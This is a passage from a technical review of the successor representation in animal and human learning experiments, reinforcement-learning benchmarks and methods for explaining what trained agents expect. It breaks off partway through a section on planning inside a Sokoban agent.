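Karn and Munn let some rats explore a maze until they reached the empty spot where food would later appear. Other rats explored for as long, but the experimenters removed them from wherever they were. Once there was food, the rats that had finished at the right spot learned fastest, followed by the other explorers, and then by rats that had never explored. Sutherland and Linggard familiarised rats with a platform in a pool, either where a hidden platform would later be or in the wrong place. Rats that had learned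 the wrong place were slower at first than rats new to the pool, but soon overtook them.

Menezes and colleagues gave a neural-network version of the successor representation 50 trials of unrewarded exploration, then 50 trials with a reward. *Targeted* exploration ended each trial at the future goal, and *mistargeted* exploration ended it somewhere else. *Continuous* exploration started from several places and lasted until time ran out. On an open 10-by-10 grid, agents generally learned faster after any of these than with no exploration, and targeted exploration helped most. When the agents had to recognise squares from images, those with mistargeted exploration did worst of all in some of the earliest rewarded trials, much as the rats had.

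Differences between the maps explain the order. Menezes and colleagues compared each map with the final map of an agent that had learned with the reward present from the beginning. Targeted exploration gave a closer match than continuous exploration, especially near the goal. Mistargeted exploration gave a poor match near the wrong location. When they multiplied the maps by the true reward, the map from targeted exploration also gave higher values to squares far from the goal, so an agent with that map already favoured the right route when the reward appeared. A version of Dyna-Q with a neural network showed no such differences between the kinds of exploration, which supports their view that the differences arise because the map depends on policy.

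That conclusion is weaker because some of the benefit of targeted exploration may come from an added replay rule rather than from the routes the agents took. To imitate the time that rats spend confined at the end of a trial, the simulation had agents in the targeted and mistargeted groups also replay a move from the final square to itself. This raised the entries for that square across the map, and agents trained without this replay failed to master the task.

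Menezes and colleagues also simulated a maze with one-way doors, which Tolman and others had used to stop rats from turning back. Agents that had explored with the doors in place later mastered the maze without doors, within a limit of 500 steps per trial, but agents that had explored without doors did not. Because the doors prevented backtracking, the map learned with them mostly predicted forward movement.

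### Slow recovery with a map that never changed

An agent can be slow to adapt even if its map is up to date. Tsurumi and Morita (2025), in *A neural network model combining the successor representation and actor-critic methods*, studied agents with an *actor*, which stores preferences among actions, and a *critic*, which stores values that it uses to train the actor. Either part could describe the agent's location by a row of the successor representation or by a plain label for the square. The agent learned its map from random moves, and the researchers then froze the map.

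In a 7-by-7 maze, they put a reward in one corner and a punishment in another, and swapped the two after the agent had reached the reward 20 times. The combination of a map in the critic and labels in the actor coped best. It had the smallest rise in the number of steps after the swap, and all 500 runs reached the new reward 20 times within the step limit. With labels in the critic and the map in the actor, 148 of the 500 runs ran out of steps. (The published averages leave those runs out, so they understate the difference.)

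Both combinations used a map learned from random moves, so the gap can't come from a map that reflects an old habit. A more likely cause is that nearby squares have similar rows in the map, so when the actor uses those rows, a preference it learns in one square spreads to others. Tsurumi and Morita found that this sped up learning in an open space but produced wrong turns in some dead ends. After a swap, the actor may also have more old preferences to undo. The agents kept practising after the change, so the experiment measured how fast they recovered, not whether their first choice was right.

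### Early experiments with people

The evidence that animals can pass a strict detour test is weaker than Tolman's reputation suggests. Russek and colleagues point out that in several detour studies, the animals set out from their usual starting place before meeting the barrier, so they could learn directly that each stretch of the old route now ended there. Even SR-TD can learn this. The results for people are clearer. In one experiment with a changing maze, SR-TD fitted people's choices poorly compared with planning from a model.

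Russek and colleagues also mention human experiments, by several of the same researchers, that tested reward changes and transition changes separately. In one, 58 participants played 20 short games. They watched two sequences of three pictures, each ending in a different reward, and said which opening picture they preferred. They then saw only the later parts of the sequences, with either the rewards or the final pictures swapped. Either swap should reverse the preference between the opening pictures. Participants changed their preferences more when the rewards were swapped than when the pictures were, but both swaps produced far more change than control games with no swap.

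A follow-up experiment added policy revaluation, and participants chose actions instead of giving ratings. The 88 participants included in the analysis moved through the rooms of a castle and made one test choice for each kind of change. The odds of switching to the newly better first move were about 2.2 times as high after a reward change as after a transition change, and 1.9 times as high as after a policy change. How often people switched did not differ reliably between transition and policy changes, but they switched much more often after all three kinds of change than in the control game.

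No single strategy accounts for these results. An agent with only stored values would fail after every kind of change, and a planner that had learned about each change would do equally well after all of them. SR-TD alone would fail completely after transition and policy changes. The results fit either a mixture of a stored map and planning or SR-Dyna with too little replay. Trouble learning new transitions could explain participants' poor performance in the transition condition, but not in the policy condition, where they learned about the change through a reward.

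### A study in which people coped with policy changes

Musial and colleagues found a different pattern in *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts*. They tested whether high-risk drinkers rely more on stored maps, which might explain some habit-like behaviour. The final sample was 520 people, half of them high-risk drinkers. Half of each group collected drinks in a virtual bar, and the other half searched a virtual apartment for cash. The apartment task with the 130 low-risk drinkers was the closest to a neutral test.

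Each apartment had ten rooms in five stages, with four routes through them. Participants made 24 trips from the first room. On the first four, only one door was open at a time, so that everyone took each route once. They then made nine trips that began in the third stage, where they could discover the change, and finally five test trips from the first room without seeing the results. The experiment included two kinds of reward change:

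| Change | What participants could discover | Odds of success, relative to the transition change |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | A room with a small reward now has a large one | 1,192 |
| Goal state | An empty room on the way to a small reward now has a large one | 713 |
| Policy | An empty room on no rewarded route now has a large reward | 765 |
| Transition | Third-stage rooms lead to different fourth-stage rooms | 1 |

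The odds ratios are so large partly because they describe a single participant in a statistical model that lets people differ, which makes them larger than ratios between group averages. Even so, participants did about as well after policy changes as after reward changes, and the difference was not significant. After a transition change, they switched to the right route no more often than they switched wrongly in a control condition where the best route had not changed.

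A planner that had learned all the changes would not fail only when the transitions changed, and SR-TD would not be expected to handle the policy change. SR-TD might have handled it if participants had often tried the worst route while learning, because the new reward appeared on that route. But they took that route on only about 1% of learning trips, and those who took it more often did no better at the policy change.

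SR-TD was also hard to test with this task. In simulations, it often failed to learn the best route initially. It succeeded after reward changes and failed after transition changes, as expected, only when it discounted the future heavily. People who don't show this pattern could therefore still be using SR-TD, though Musial and colleagues found no settings at which it reproduced what people did.

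### A map built under a random policy

Their preferred explanation is that people do store a successor map, but one based on random choices at every junction. Such a map gives every route some weight, including routes the person has learned to avoid, so it can register a new reward anywhere.

In the corridor, a random policy goes right half the time. With 1 at home and 2 at G, its map gives x1 a value of 0.9 × (0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1) = 1.35. That is more than home's 1, so the agent goes right at x0 and x1. With the habit's map, it had gone home. But 1.35 is still too low, because x1 is worth 1.8 to an agent that goes right both times. This error can also lead to a wrong choice. If home is worth 1.7, the random policy's map gives x1 a value of 1.665, so the agent goes home even though going right twice would have given x1 a value of 1.8.

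A random-policy map fails after a transition change in the same way as the map SR-TD learns. Trips that start in the third stage update only the rows for the rooms visited, so the rows for the first two stages still predict the old destinations.

Musial and colleagues suggest that people built the map during the four forced trips. One trip along each route is too little for SR-TD, which passes predictions back one room at a time. Their simulated learner therefore first learned a one-step model, converted it into a random-policy map by matrix inversion, and held that map fixed for the rest of the learning stage. Eligibility traces are a simpler alternative because they update every room on a path at once, and Kahn and colleagues found signs of them in people.

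The main alternative explanation is a planner that learns about rewards quickly and about transitions slowly. It would handle a policy change, because the new information is about rewards, but could fail after a transition change because its model would be out of date. Each third-stage room appeared three times in the middle stage. With a transition learning rate of 0.1, one of the values that Musial and colleagues simulated, three visits move the model only 27% of the way to the new arrangement.

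The researchers compared the two explanations using the Bayesian information criterion, a measure of fit that penalises extra parameters; lower scores are better. A random-policy map that kept columns for only four possible reward locations averaged 141.3 across the 130 participants, and the slow-transition planner averaged 148.3. Letting both the map and stored action values guide choices improved the map's score to 129.3. These differences are modest. The researchers had identified the slow-transition planner as a rival explanation before collecting the data, but they turned to random-policy maps only after seeing that their planned models did not fit. They acknowledge that they can't tell from the data which explanation is correct.

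Participants also answered faster after transition changes (529 milliseconds) than after reward changes (576) or policy changes (596). Musial and colleagues argue that a planner should have needed the same time for each, whereas someone using a predictive map would have found the choice easy after a transition change, because neither the relevant rows of the map nor the rewards had changed. But a planner whose model had barely changed might also have found it easy to choose the old route. In the earlier picture experiment, people were slower after transition changes, as if they were doing extra work to correct the map.

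More trips in the middle stage could distinguish between the explanations. The slow planner would eventually learn the new transitions and switch routes, but the map's rows for the first two stages would stay the same however often participants started in the third.

The two sets of human experiments gave different results on policy revaluation, the test most relevant to what a map assumes about behaviour. In the castle task, people handled policy changes about as badly as transition changes, which suggests they relied on a map tied to their learned habits. In the apartment task, they handled policy changes about as well as reward changes. The forced trips along every route may explain this better result, but the apartment task was also larger, and nobody has yet run it with and without the forced trips.

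Drinking habits made no clear difference to these results. In the bar, however, both groups showed a smaller advantage for reward and policy changes over transition changes, and the fitted models gave more weight to stored action values. A predictive map may therefore influence a person's choices less in some settings than in others.

### The default representation

Piray and Daw's method, introduced earlier, penalises departures from a default policy and relies on a map called the *default representation*. This map also assumes a fixed policy, but the agent corrects for reward when using it. Committing to an action that the default takes with probability p incurs a penalty of λ ln(1/p), where λ sets how heavily departures are penalised. The agent looks for the policy with the highest reward after subtracting these penalties.

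The map itself is

D = (diag(exp(−r/λ)) − P)⁻¹

where P is the default policy's transition matrix between non-final states, and r lists the rewards or costs in those states. Multiplying D by the matrix of chances of moving from each state to each final one gives h(s, g). If the rewards and costs in r are all zero, D is the successor representation without discounting, and h(s, g) is the probability that the default policy, starting in s, ends at g. Otherwise, h(s, g) weights each path to g by the exponential of the reward collected along the way divided by λ, so it is no longer a probability. The best achievable value V then satisfies

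exp(V(s)/λ) = Σ h(s, g) exp(r(g)/λ)

with the sum running over final states g. An ordinary map would average the rewards themselves. Averaging their exponentials lets the best outcome dominate when λ is small, even if the default policy seldom reaches it.

Suppose the default policy is the corridor's original habit, which from x0 ends at G with probability 0.01 and at home with probability 0.99. With rewards of 2 at G and 1 at home, and λ = 0.1, the formula gives x0 a value of 1.54. Going right twice earns 2 minus a penalty of 2 × 0.1 × ln 10 = 0.46, which is also 1.54. The resulting policy goes right more than 99% of the time in both rooms, so the agent passes the policy test using a map learned under a habit of going home.

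The penalty for departing from the default strongly affects the agent's choices, though. At λ = 1, the penalty for the two right turns would be 4.6, more than G is worth, and the agent goes right at x0 only 12% of the time. An action that the default never takes has an infinite penalty, so the default has to include every action the agent might need. A default that chooses at random does this, and it penalises all available actions at a junction equally.

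Like a random-policy map, the default representation handles new rewards at final states regardless of the agent's recent route. After a transition change, the agent has to correct the map, and Piray and Daw proposed doing this with the low-rank update described earlier. Musial and colleagues conclude that a default representation with this correction does not fit their neutral-setting data, because participants in that setting failed after transition changes. An uncorrected default representation would also fail after transition changes, so the pattern of passes and failures alone can't distinguish it from a random-policy map.

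### What choices reveal about a stored map

A single choice shows which option the agent ranks higher, but many different maps produce the same ranking. Suppose an agent's map is based on going right at x1 with probability q. With rewards of 1 at home and 2 at G, the value of x1 under that map is 0.9 × (1 + q). This is more than 1 whenever q is above 1/9, which is slightly higher than the original habit's 0.1. Going right at x0 therefore shows only that the agent's q is at least 1/9.

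An experimenter could learn more by varying the reward. If G is worth g, the agent should begin to go right when g passes 1 + 1/(9q):

| Policy that the map assumes at x1 | Reward at G above which the agent goes right |
|---|---|
| Right 10% of the time | 2.11 |
| Right 50% of the time | 1.22 |
| Always right | 1.11 |

The experimenter could find the switching point and calculate q from it without access to the map, but would need to know the agent's discount factor, since heavier discounting also raises the switching point. The agent must also not practise between tests, because practice would change the map. The human experiments described here used one set of rewards for each kind of change, so they can suggest whether a map is biased towards old routes but not by how much.

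A precise switching point would not show that the agent has a map, because a planner with γ = 0.9 would also switch at 1.11, just like an agent with a map for "always right". Changing a transition can distinguish the two, provided the experimenter checks that the agent learned about the change where it happened. Someone who fails to adapt may have missed the change, or may have an accurate map but an actor whose preferences are slow to change. Someone who adapts may have planned at the moment of choice or repaired the map by replay beforehand. Time pressure during the choice should impair planning more, while a distracting task during the preceding rest should impair replay more.

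Musial and colleagues also asked participants to rate how much reward each first move would lead to, and the main results matched those from choices. In principle, ratings could separate explanations that predict the same choices. In the corridor, a random-policy map and a planner both send the agent right when G is worth 2, but the map values x1 at 1.35 and the planner values it at 1.8. The participants' scale ran from no reward to lots of reward without showing any numbers, so it was better suited to comparing options than to measuring a difference of that size. A person might also work out a rating by planning, even if their choices came from a map.

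## Benchmark results for policy-conditioned maps

Benchmarks for maps that take the policy as an input test *zero-shot reinforcement learning*, which resembles reward revaluation on a larger scale. The learner first trains on a fixed set of recorded moves without rewards. The experimenter then reveals a reward, the learner converts it into a code, and the policy for that code runs in a simulator without further learning or planning. The score is the reward the policy collects.

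Most of the published scores come from simulated bodies, such as a two-legged walker, a cheetah and a four-legged robot, or from a point that moves through a maze. The training data usually comes from ExORL, a public collection of data from agents that explored without a task. In that case, the behaviour policy is an exploration method, and the alternative policies are those that suit rewards revealed only after training.

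### The 2022 comparison

Touati and colleagues compared a forward-backward map with ten successor-feature methods, each of which obtained its features differently. They used 13 tasks in four environments and three exploration datasets, and ran every combination with ten random seeds. The learner received the rewards of 10,000 sampled states, except in the maze, where it received the goal directly. They judged the results against offline TD3, a standard algorithm that they trained separately for each task on the same datasets with the task's rewards added.

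The forward-backward map reached 81% of that yardstick on average. Successor features built from Laplacian eigenfunctions, which change slowly along the recorded paths, reached 74%. The other nine kinds of successor features did well in some environments and badly in others. In the maze, the x and y coordinates describe the state completely, but several methods still failed because a reward at one spot is not a weighted sum of x and y. On the four-legged robot, even features from an untrained random network did surprisingly well, so a good score there is weak evidence that a method has learned a good description of the world.

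The dataset also affected the results. The forward-backward map did best, at 85%, on data from random network distillation (RND), an exploration method that seeks out states its own network predicts poorly. Scoring against offline TD3 understates the dataset's influence, because poor data lower both methods' scores. On one of the three datasets, offline TD3 itself did badly on every task for the four-legged robot. Touati and colleagues also caution that all their environments were deterministic, and that these methods can't handle tasks that need behaviour too different from the recorded actions.

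### Small and narrow datasets

*Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning from Low Quality Data* (Jeen, Bewley and Cullen, 2023) tested the effect of less helpful recordings, using three ExORL datasets cut to 100,000 moves each. One dataset came from RND, one from an agent that had learned a set of distinguishable skills, and one from random actions.

In the maze, the forward-backward model's predicted values rose as the data became scarcer or less varied, while the policies' actual returns stayed low. This happened because the model overestimated the value of untried actions, as described earlier. To isolate this effect, Jeen and colleagues deleted every leftward move from a maze dataset. The remaining moves were enough to reach two goals, but the model overestimated the value of the missing moves and its policies reached neither goal.

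Their remedy was *conservative training*, which adds a penalty that pushes down predictions for actions outside the data relative to those inside it. One version lowers the predicted values and the other lowers the predicted visits. The value version completed both tasks in the altered maze. The table gives scores across all tasks, averaged after leaving out the highest and lowest quarters:

| Training data | No penalty | Penalty on values | Penalty on visits |
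|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 moves, all three datasets | 99 | 148 | 136 |
| Full size, all three datasets | 256 | 267 | 271 |
| Full size, RND only | 389 | 390 | 396 |
| Full size, random actions only | 111 | 131 | 133 |

The ordinary model lost 157 points when the data was cut, and the penalty on values recovered 49 of them, about a third. With the full datasets, the penalties made little difference except on random actions. Jeen and colleagues explain that a larger dataset is more likely to contain the actions the learned policy prefers, so the penalties have less to correct.

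On the small datasets, the value version also scored 20% higher than CQL, a conservative algorithm that trains separately for each task. On the D4RL benchmark, whose recordings come largely from agents pursuing one task, the ordinary forward-backward model failed every task and reached only 10% of CQL's score. The two penalties raised its score 5.6-fold and 6.8-fold, but both versions remained below CQL. When the recorded behaviour was narrower, the model needed the penalty more, but the penalty could make up for less of the missing experience.

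A map with lowered visits can be a worse forecast than one without. The penalty reduces the predicted visits to every future state after an untried action, but in a world with no final states, the discounted visits in a row must add up to 1/(1 − γ) because the agent is always in some state. Lowering them can also make a dangerous action look safer, because a smaller entry for a pit beyond x1 would raise the value of going right. Jeen and colleagues assume that rewards are never negative, which avoids this second problem.

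### Humanoid control

A *behavioural foundation model* is an agent that trains once and can then produce policies for many tasks. Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models*, built one for a simulated human body with 69 control signals. Unguided exploration seldom produces useful movement in a body this complex and unstable, so they changed the training in two ways. The agent collected its own data throughout training by running policies for many codes. A second network compared the states those policies visited with about 29 hours of human motion capture, and training favoured policies that resembled the recorded motions. The recordings contained body positions but no actions, so the agent had to learn how to produce the movements.

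The agent's own past policies, which filled its replay buffer, therefore shaped the model, as did the recorded people, whose behaviour influenced which policies the agent learned.

The tests covered 45 rewards, 50 poses to reach and 990 unseen motions to follow. Across these categories, the model averaged 73.4% of the best specialised algorithm's score. On the reward tasks it reached 61% of the score of TD3, which trained from scratch for every reward. A version with 288 million parameters instead of 25 million reached 72%.

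Some of the shortfall may come from the model's human-like movement. Fifty people compared video clips from the reward tasks. They judged the smaller model more human-like in 83% of cases and TD3 in 4%, and rated the two about equally successful. The model performed worst on movements far from the motion-capture data, such as those on the ground.

Tirinzoni and colleagues also trained a forward-backward model offline on all 30 million moves that one of their agents had collected as it trained. The offline model did substantially worse than that agent. It could not correct overrated actions by trying them, and it trained without the pull towards human motion, so the comparison doesn't show how much each difference contributed.

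Motion capture changed which policies the model's codes represent, but the scores don't show whether it also made the predictions for a given policy more accurate. The motion-following test came closest to measuring state visits. It used the *earth mover's distance*, the least total movement needed to turn one set of states into another, to compare the states the agent visited with those in the requested motion. This distance measures how closely the agent followed the request, but not whether its map had predicted where it would go.

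### Taking the training tasks from the data

Before any reward is known, most learners choose which task codes to practise on by drawing them at random from all directions. *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud, 2026) shows why this works badly when codes have many dimensions. For a random task, the expected variance in return between policies equals the total variance of the policies' expected features divided by the number of dimensions. If the total stays bounded as the number of dimensions grows, good and bad policies get nearly the same return on most random tasks, and noise obscures the learning signal.

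The learner gets its training tasks from recorded behaviour. It picks a stretch of a recording, adds up the discounted features of its states and uses the resulting direction as a task. It then fits a distribution to many such directions and samples its training tasks from that distribution, so in effect it practises going where recorded agents went.

With RND data for the walker, the cheetah and the four-legged robot, sampling tasks from the data scored higher than random task sampling in 13 of 15 comparisons and about the same in the other two. The average gain was 20%, and the advantage grew with code length. At 750 and 1,000 numbers per code, random task sampling nearly failed on the cheetah and the walker, while sampling from the data remained fairly stable. Mixing random tasks back in lowered performance for almost all methods.

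This remedy ties the model more closely to the habitual policies. If a learner took its tasks from whole episodes of the corridor's original habit, only one task in a hundred would reward reaching G, and the map for "always right" would get very little training. Bendib and colleagues acknowledge that possible but rarely recorded behaviour may be underrepresented. Their test tasks were ordinary movements such as walking, running and jumping, which a varied dataset is likely to contain in some form. The 20% gain may not carry over to policies that differ greatly from anything recorded.

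### A simpler map with higher scores

Zheng and colleagues ran a newer comparison of seven methods on ten groups of tasks. They reimplemented every method because earlier papers had reported inconsistent results on the same benchmarks. Their own one-step method, described earlier, scored 1.4 times as high as the forward-backward method on average, though the results varied widely. Scores are comparable only within a row:

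| Tasks | Forward-backward | One-step version | Best of the other five methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot | 246 | 645 | 546 |
| Cheetah | 271 | 378 | 187 |
| Walker | 400 | 379 | 619 |
| Moving a single cube | 2 | 3 | 30 |

The one-step map describes only the policy that collected the data, so its training targets never depend on guesses about untried actions. When actions are continuous, training also keeps the improved policy close to the recorded actions. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the method may underperform on tasks that need several rounds of policy improvement.

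*Geometric horizon models*, which generate examples of future states instead of storing visit counts, offer a similar shortcut. *Imagining Goals with Geometric Horizon Models for Policy Generalization* (2026) notes that modelling the mixture of policies behind a dataset is simpler than modelling an arbitrary policy, because the learner bootstraps only from actions in the data. If the learner doesn't need to join separate recordings, it can skip bootstrapping and train directly on recorded future states. With either method, the resulting map describes the mixture of policies that produced the data.

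The one-step map often produces better policies than a map trained to predict where the improved policy leads, even though it makes no such predictions. Its higher scores could therefore easily be mistaken for evidence of better forecasts.

### What the return leaves out

A map affects a benchmark score only through the actions it leads the agent to choose. Suppose the corridor's only reward is at G. One learned map gives G an entry of 0.81 after "right" at x0, and another gives it 0.01. If both maps favour "right" at x0 and x1, both agents reach G and earn 0.81. The maps get the same score, although the second map's entry is too low by a factor of 81.

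*Spectral Alignment in Forward-Backward Representations via Temporal Abstraction* (2026) bounds the error in the best action values by the error in the predicted visits, so accurate visits guarantee accurate values. Values can also be accurate when the predicted visits are wrong, because the errors can cancel or fall on states that carry no reward.

Researchers can also get good behaviour out of a model without relying on its predictions. In their search for varied behaviour, Bendib and colleagues judged every candidate policy by running it. The quality of the resulting collection levelled off early in training, well before the model's zero-shot scores did. This suggests that the model contained useful policies before it could reliably pick the right one for a given reward.

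### Predicted and actual visits compared

In *Temporal Difference Flows*, Farebrother, Pirotta and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test of predicted state visits for policies other than the one that collected the data. They trained a separate TD3 policy for each of 19 tasks, froze it, and then trained geometric horizon models to predict its future states. The training data for these models were ten million transitions collected by an RND agent. To test the predictions at γ = 0.99, they ran each policy from 64 starting states. For each start, they compared 2,048 of the visited states, sampled according to the discount, with 2,048 states sampled from the model.

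They tried several kinds of generative model, including *flow matching*, which gradually transforms random noise into a sample. Their improved version bootstraps from the earlier model's whole transformation instead of only its finished samples, which makes training less noisy. These are the average results for the walker:

| Model | Earth mover's distance from actual states | Mean squared error in value |
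|---|---|---|
| Improved flow matching | 11.92 | 28 |
| Basic flow matching | 13.53 | 225 |
| Generative adversarial network | 24.51 | 3,691 |
| Variational autoencoder | 111.73 | 2,458 |

The improved version reduced the distance by only 12% but cut the squared error in value by a factor of eight. The adversarial network's states were much closer to the real ones than the autoencoder's, yet its value estimates were worse. The same reversal occurred on the cheetah. Farebrother and colleagues point out that a model's errors may fall mostly on states where the reward is negligible, so error in value does not reliably indicate error in visits.

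The best models predicted value fairly accurately. These tasks give a reward of at most 1 per step, so no value can exceed 100. The typical error was about 5 on the walker, 3 in the maze and 12 on the other two bodies. The distances are harder to interpret because they depend on the units of each body's state, and because two finite samples would differ somewhat even if the model were perfect.

A second experiment tested whether the predictions were good enough to choose between policies. Farebrother and colleagues trained a forward-backward model, then trained geometric horizon models to predict where each of its policies led. During a task, the agent compared the policies for 256 codes, including the usual code for the reward, and took the action of the policy with the highest predicted value. Predictions from the best geometric horizon models raised returns by about 30% or more over using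 the usual code alone. Predictions from the forward-backward model itself lowered returns on average, with significant drops in three of the four environments.

The candidate policies were the same in both cases, so the difference came from the predictions. Picking the highest of 256 estimates also favours policies whose estimates happen to be too high. A forward-backward model can therefore supply a good policy for a reward and still give poor estimates for its other policies. This is a serious weakness for an observer who wants predictions about a policy they have chosen themselves.

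Comparisons like this are rare. The earlier examples were Zheng and colleagues' check in a three-state world and Bagatella and colleagues' finding that forward-backward visit densities were often poor. The other main results above are returns, rankings by human judges or distances from a requested motion.

Farebrother and colleagues' test was also favourable. The ten million moves they used came from an agent that sought out unfamiliar states, and the policies they predicted had each been trained to do a task well. Jeen and colleagues' small and narrow datasets, where predicted values rose while returns stayed low, would be a much harder test of predicted visits. None of these studies compares predicted with actual visits on such datasets, where the habitual policy should distort the predictions most.

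## Reading expectations out of trained agents

Many trained agents have no predictive map to read. A Q-learner stores one value for each action in each state, and a neural network's internal activity is unlabelled. An observer who wants to know what such an agent expects can train a map alongside it or try to decode the expectation from its activity. Both approaches have worked in small worlds, but the training targets or labels determine which policy the answer describes.

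### Belief maps

Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, took the first approach. They wanted to explain an agent's action by the outcome the agent was pursuing. Their *belief map*, H, is a state-action successor map with a column for every later pair of state and action. The agent learns it from the same moves as its action values, Q. After action a takes the agent from s to s′ with reward r, the two updates are

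Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γQ(s′, â) − Q(s, a) ]

H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α [ 1ₛₐ + γH(s′, â) − H(s, a) ]

Here â is the action with the highest value at s′, and 1ₛₐ is a table of zeros with a single 1 for the pair (s, a). The map therefore describes an agent that acts greedily after the first action. During training the agents also took some random actions, which the map's predictions leave out.

Yau and colleagues call H and Q *consistent* if multiplying each entry of H(s, a) by the matching reward and summing gives Q(s, a). They prove that if both tables start at zero and the reward depends only on the state and action, the tables stay consistent after every update. The proof is by induction. The tables are consistent at the start because both are zero. If they are consistent before an update, multiplying the H update by the rewards and summing turns 1ₛₐ into r and each H into the corresponding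 Q, which gives the Q update.

In the corridor, suppose the move from x1 to G gives a reward of 1 and α is 0.5. The first trip to G raises the value of "right" at x1 to 0.5, and H's entry for that pair in its own row also becomes 0.5. On the next trip, the first move raises the value of "right" at x0 to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225, and the entry for "right" at x1 in the row for "right" at x0 also becomes 0.225. These two numbers match, as the theorem guarantees, although both are still well below their final value of 0.9.

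The word "faithful" needs some care, because many different tables would give the same Q-values when multiplied by the rewards. H is distinctive because it copies the learning history step by step, so each entry records how much weight the learned values have come to place on a particular later move. "Belief" is a generous name for this record, since the agent never uses it to choose an action and would behave identically without it.

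The guarantee also fails for neural networks, because their random starting weights invalidate the first step of the proof. Yau and colleagues warn that an observer could then attribute the wrong intention to an agent.

### Blackjack, cartpole and taxi

The method was tested on three standard games. In simplified blackjack, the agent could only take another card ("hit") or stop ("stick"). When the agent had 10 against a dealer's 7, the map for hitting showed it continuing to hit until its total was high. The map peaked at 20 because so many cards count as ten.

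They then compared a well-trained agent with one trained on a small, fixed replay buffer, on a hand totalling 7 against a dealer's 5. The second agent's map gave more weight to going bust after a hit, and this agent stuck too early. No single card can bust a total of 7, so the exaggerated danger must have come from later hits. As in the corridor, such a buffer can easily cause this by chance. A hit on 12 goes bust 31% of the time, but if the buffer holds only ten such hits, there is about one chance in six that at least half of them went bust.

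Yau and colleagues also simulated both agents forwards. Simulation in the real game forecasts outcomes better than the belief map because it uses the real odds, but the belief map is more useful for diagnosis because it shows the odds the agent had learned.

In cartpole, an agent balances a pole on a moving cart. The simulator is deterministic, so repeated runs from the same starting point were identical, yet the belief map spread over many states. Yau and colleagues attribute the spread to the agent's coarse state representation, which grouped positions and speeds into 162 bins. As with the merged rooms in the corridor, the result partly reflects the agent's habits.

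In the taxi game, the agent picks up a passenger and drives to a destination. At first the maps showed several possible routes at once, but they narrowed to the single shortest path as the trip went on.

### Contrasting one action with another

To explain why an agent preferred action a to action b, Yau and colleagues subtract one map from the other:

G(s, a, b) = H(s, a) − H(s, b)

In the taxi game, comparing the best and second-best actions sometimes revealed two separate, equally good routes. In another case, the second-best action left the taxi where it was. Under the update rule, the map for that action is one wasted move followed by the map for the best action, because the agent returns to the greedy policy immediately afterwards.

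The contrast therefore compares single actions, not policies. Suppose the corridor's only reward is at home. After a forced "right" at x0, the greedy agent turns back at x1, so the contrast with "left" shows 0.9 more visits to x1, 0.09 fewer to home and no change at G. An observer who wanted to know what would happen if the agent kept going right might conclude that it would never reach G, when in fact it always would.

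Van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018), in *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, had already proposed comparing whole policies. A user asks, for example, why the agent goes up and then right instead of going right until it hits a wall. The method adds a bonus to the agent's values for the actions in the question, derives an alternative policy from the adjusted values, and simulates both policies with a model of the world. The explanation lists the consequences that differ between the two.

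The bonus fades with distance from the current state, so the simulated agent gradually returns to its learned policy. The alternative is therefore temporary, and how long it lasts depends on a setting that the user may never see. The basic version also keeps only the most probable path. Still, the method comes closer to what people seem to want. In a pilot survey, 82 people tended to favour example explanations about policies over those about single actions.

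### Separating chance from delay

A discounted entry also doesn't show when something will happen. An entry of about 0.08 for G could mean a one-in-ten chance of arriving there in two steps or a certainty of arriving in 24 steps.

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025) explain a policy by predicting outcomes for each future step. The observer picks any first action, and the explained policy chooses the rest. The learner keeps a separate prediction for each number of steps and trains the h-step prediction from the (h − 1)-step one, using the next action that the explained policy would take, so it can learn from data collected by a different, exploratory policy. Researchers originally proposed this kind of learning as a remedy for the deadly triad, because no prediction is trained on itself.

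In a version of the taxi game with fuel and traffic added, the predictions for an agent with 10 units of fuel showed it heading straight for the passenger, with a pickup most likely after 4 or 5 steps. With 9 units, they showed it refuelling first and picking up the passenger at step 18 or later. This change of plan would have been hard to see in a single discounted total.

Ruggeri and colleagues also checked their predictions against exact probabilities, including for actions the agent would not have chosen. Average errors were small for both chosen and unchosen actions, but the largest errors were usually worse for unchosen ones:

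| Predicted event | Largest error, chosen actions | Largest error, unchosen actions |
|---|---|---|
| Drop-off | 0.12 | 0.44 |
| Pickup | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Refuelling | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| Running out of fuel | 0.17 | 0.34 |
| Traffic | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Moving | 0.28 | 0.78 |

An error of 0.78 in a probability is close to the maximum of 1. Ruggeri and colleagues conclude that the explanations are reliable for all actions, which seems too generous for an observer who cares about one particular unchosen action. All the test states came from running the explained policy, so the figures don't cover states that only another policy would reach.

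*Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2024) instead changes the agent's own value estimator so that it outputs the next several expected rewards separately. This ties the readout more closely to the agent's choices than a separate record would, but it covers only rewards, not states.

### What the impossibility theorem rules out

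Yau and colleagues trained their map alongside the agent because, they argue, no method can recover an agent's expected future after ordinary training. Their proof uses a start state with two actions, each leading to a different room. In each room, one action gives a reward of 2 and the other a reward of 1. Both first actions have an optimal value of 2, so one cannot tell from the start state's value which room the agent expects to enter.

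The example shows that a value does not determine a path, which is weaker than the general claim. An observer who has the whole table of Q-values and knows what each action does can trace the path by following the highest-valued action in each state. This method fails only when actions tie. In a tie, a table-based learner may have no settled expectation to find, and the belief map for an earlier state would mix the two branches according to how the learner had recently broken the tie.

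A neural network computes much more than its outputs, so two networks with identical outputs can differ internally. One might represent the room the agent is about to enter. The theorem does not cover whether an observer could find that information.

### Plans inside a Sokoban agent

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) found such information in an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them. The agent was a recurrent network with three layers and no built-in model of the game. Each layer's activity had the same 8-by-8 layout as the board, with 32 numbers for each square.

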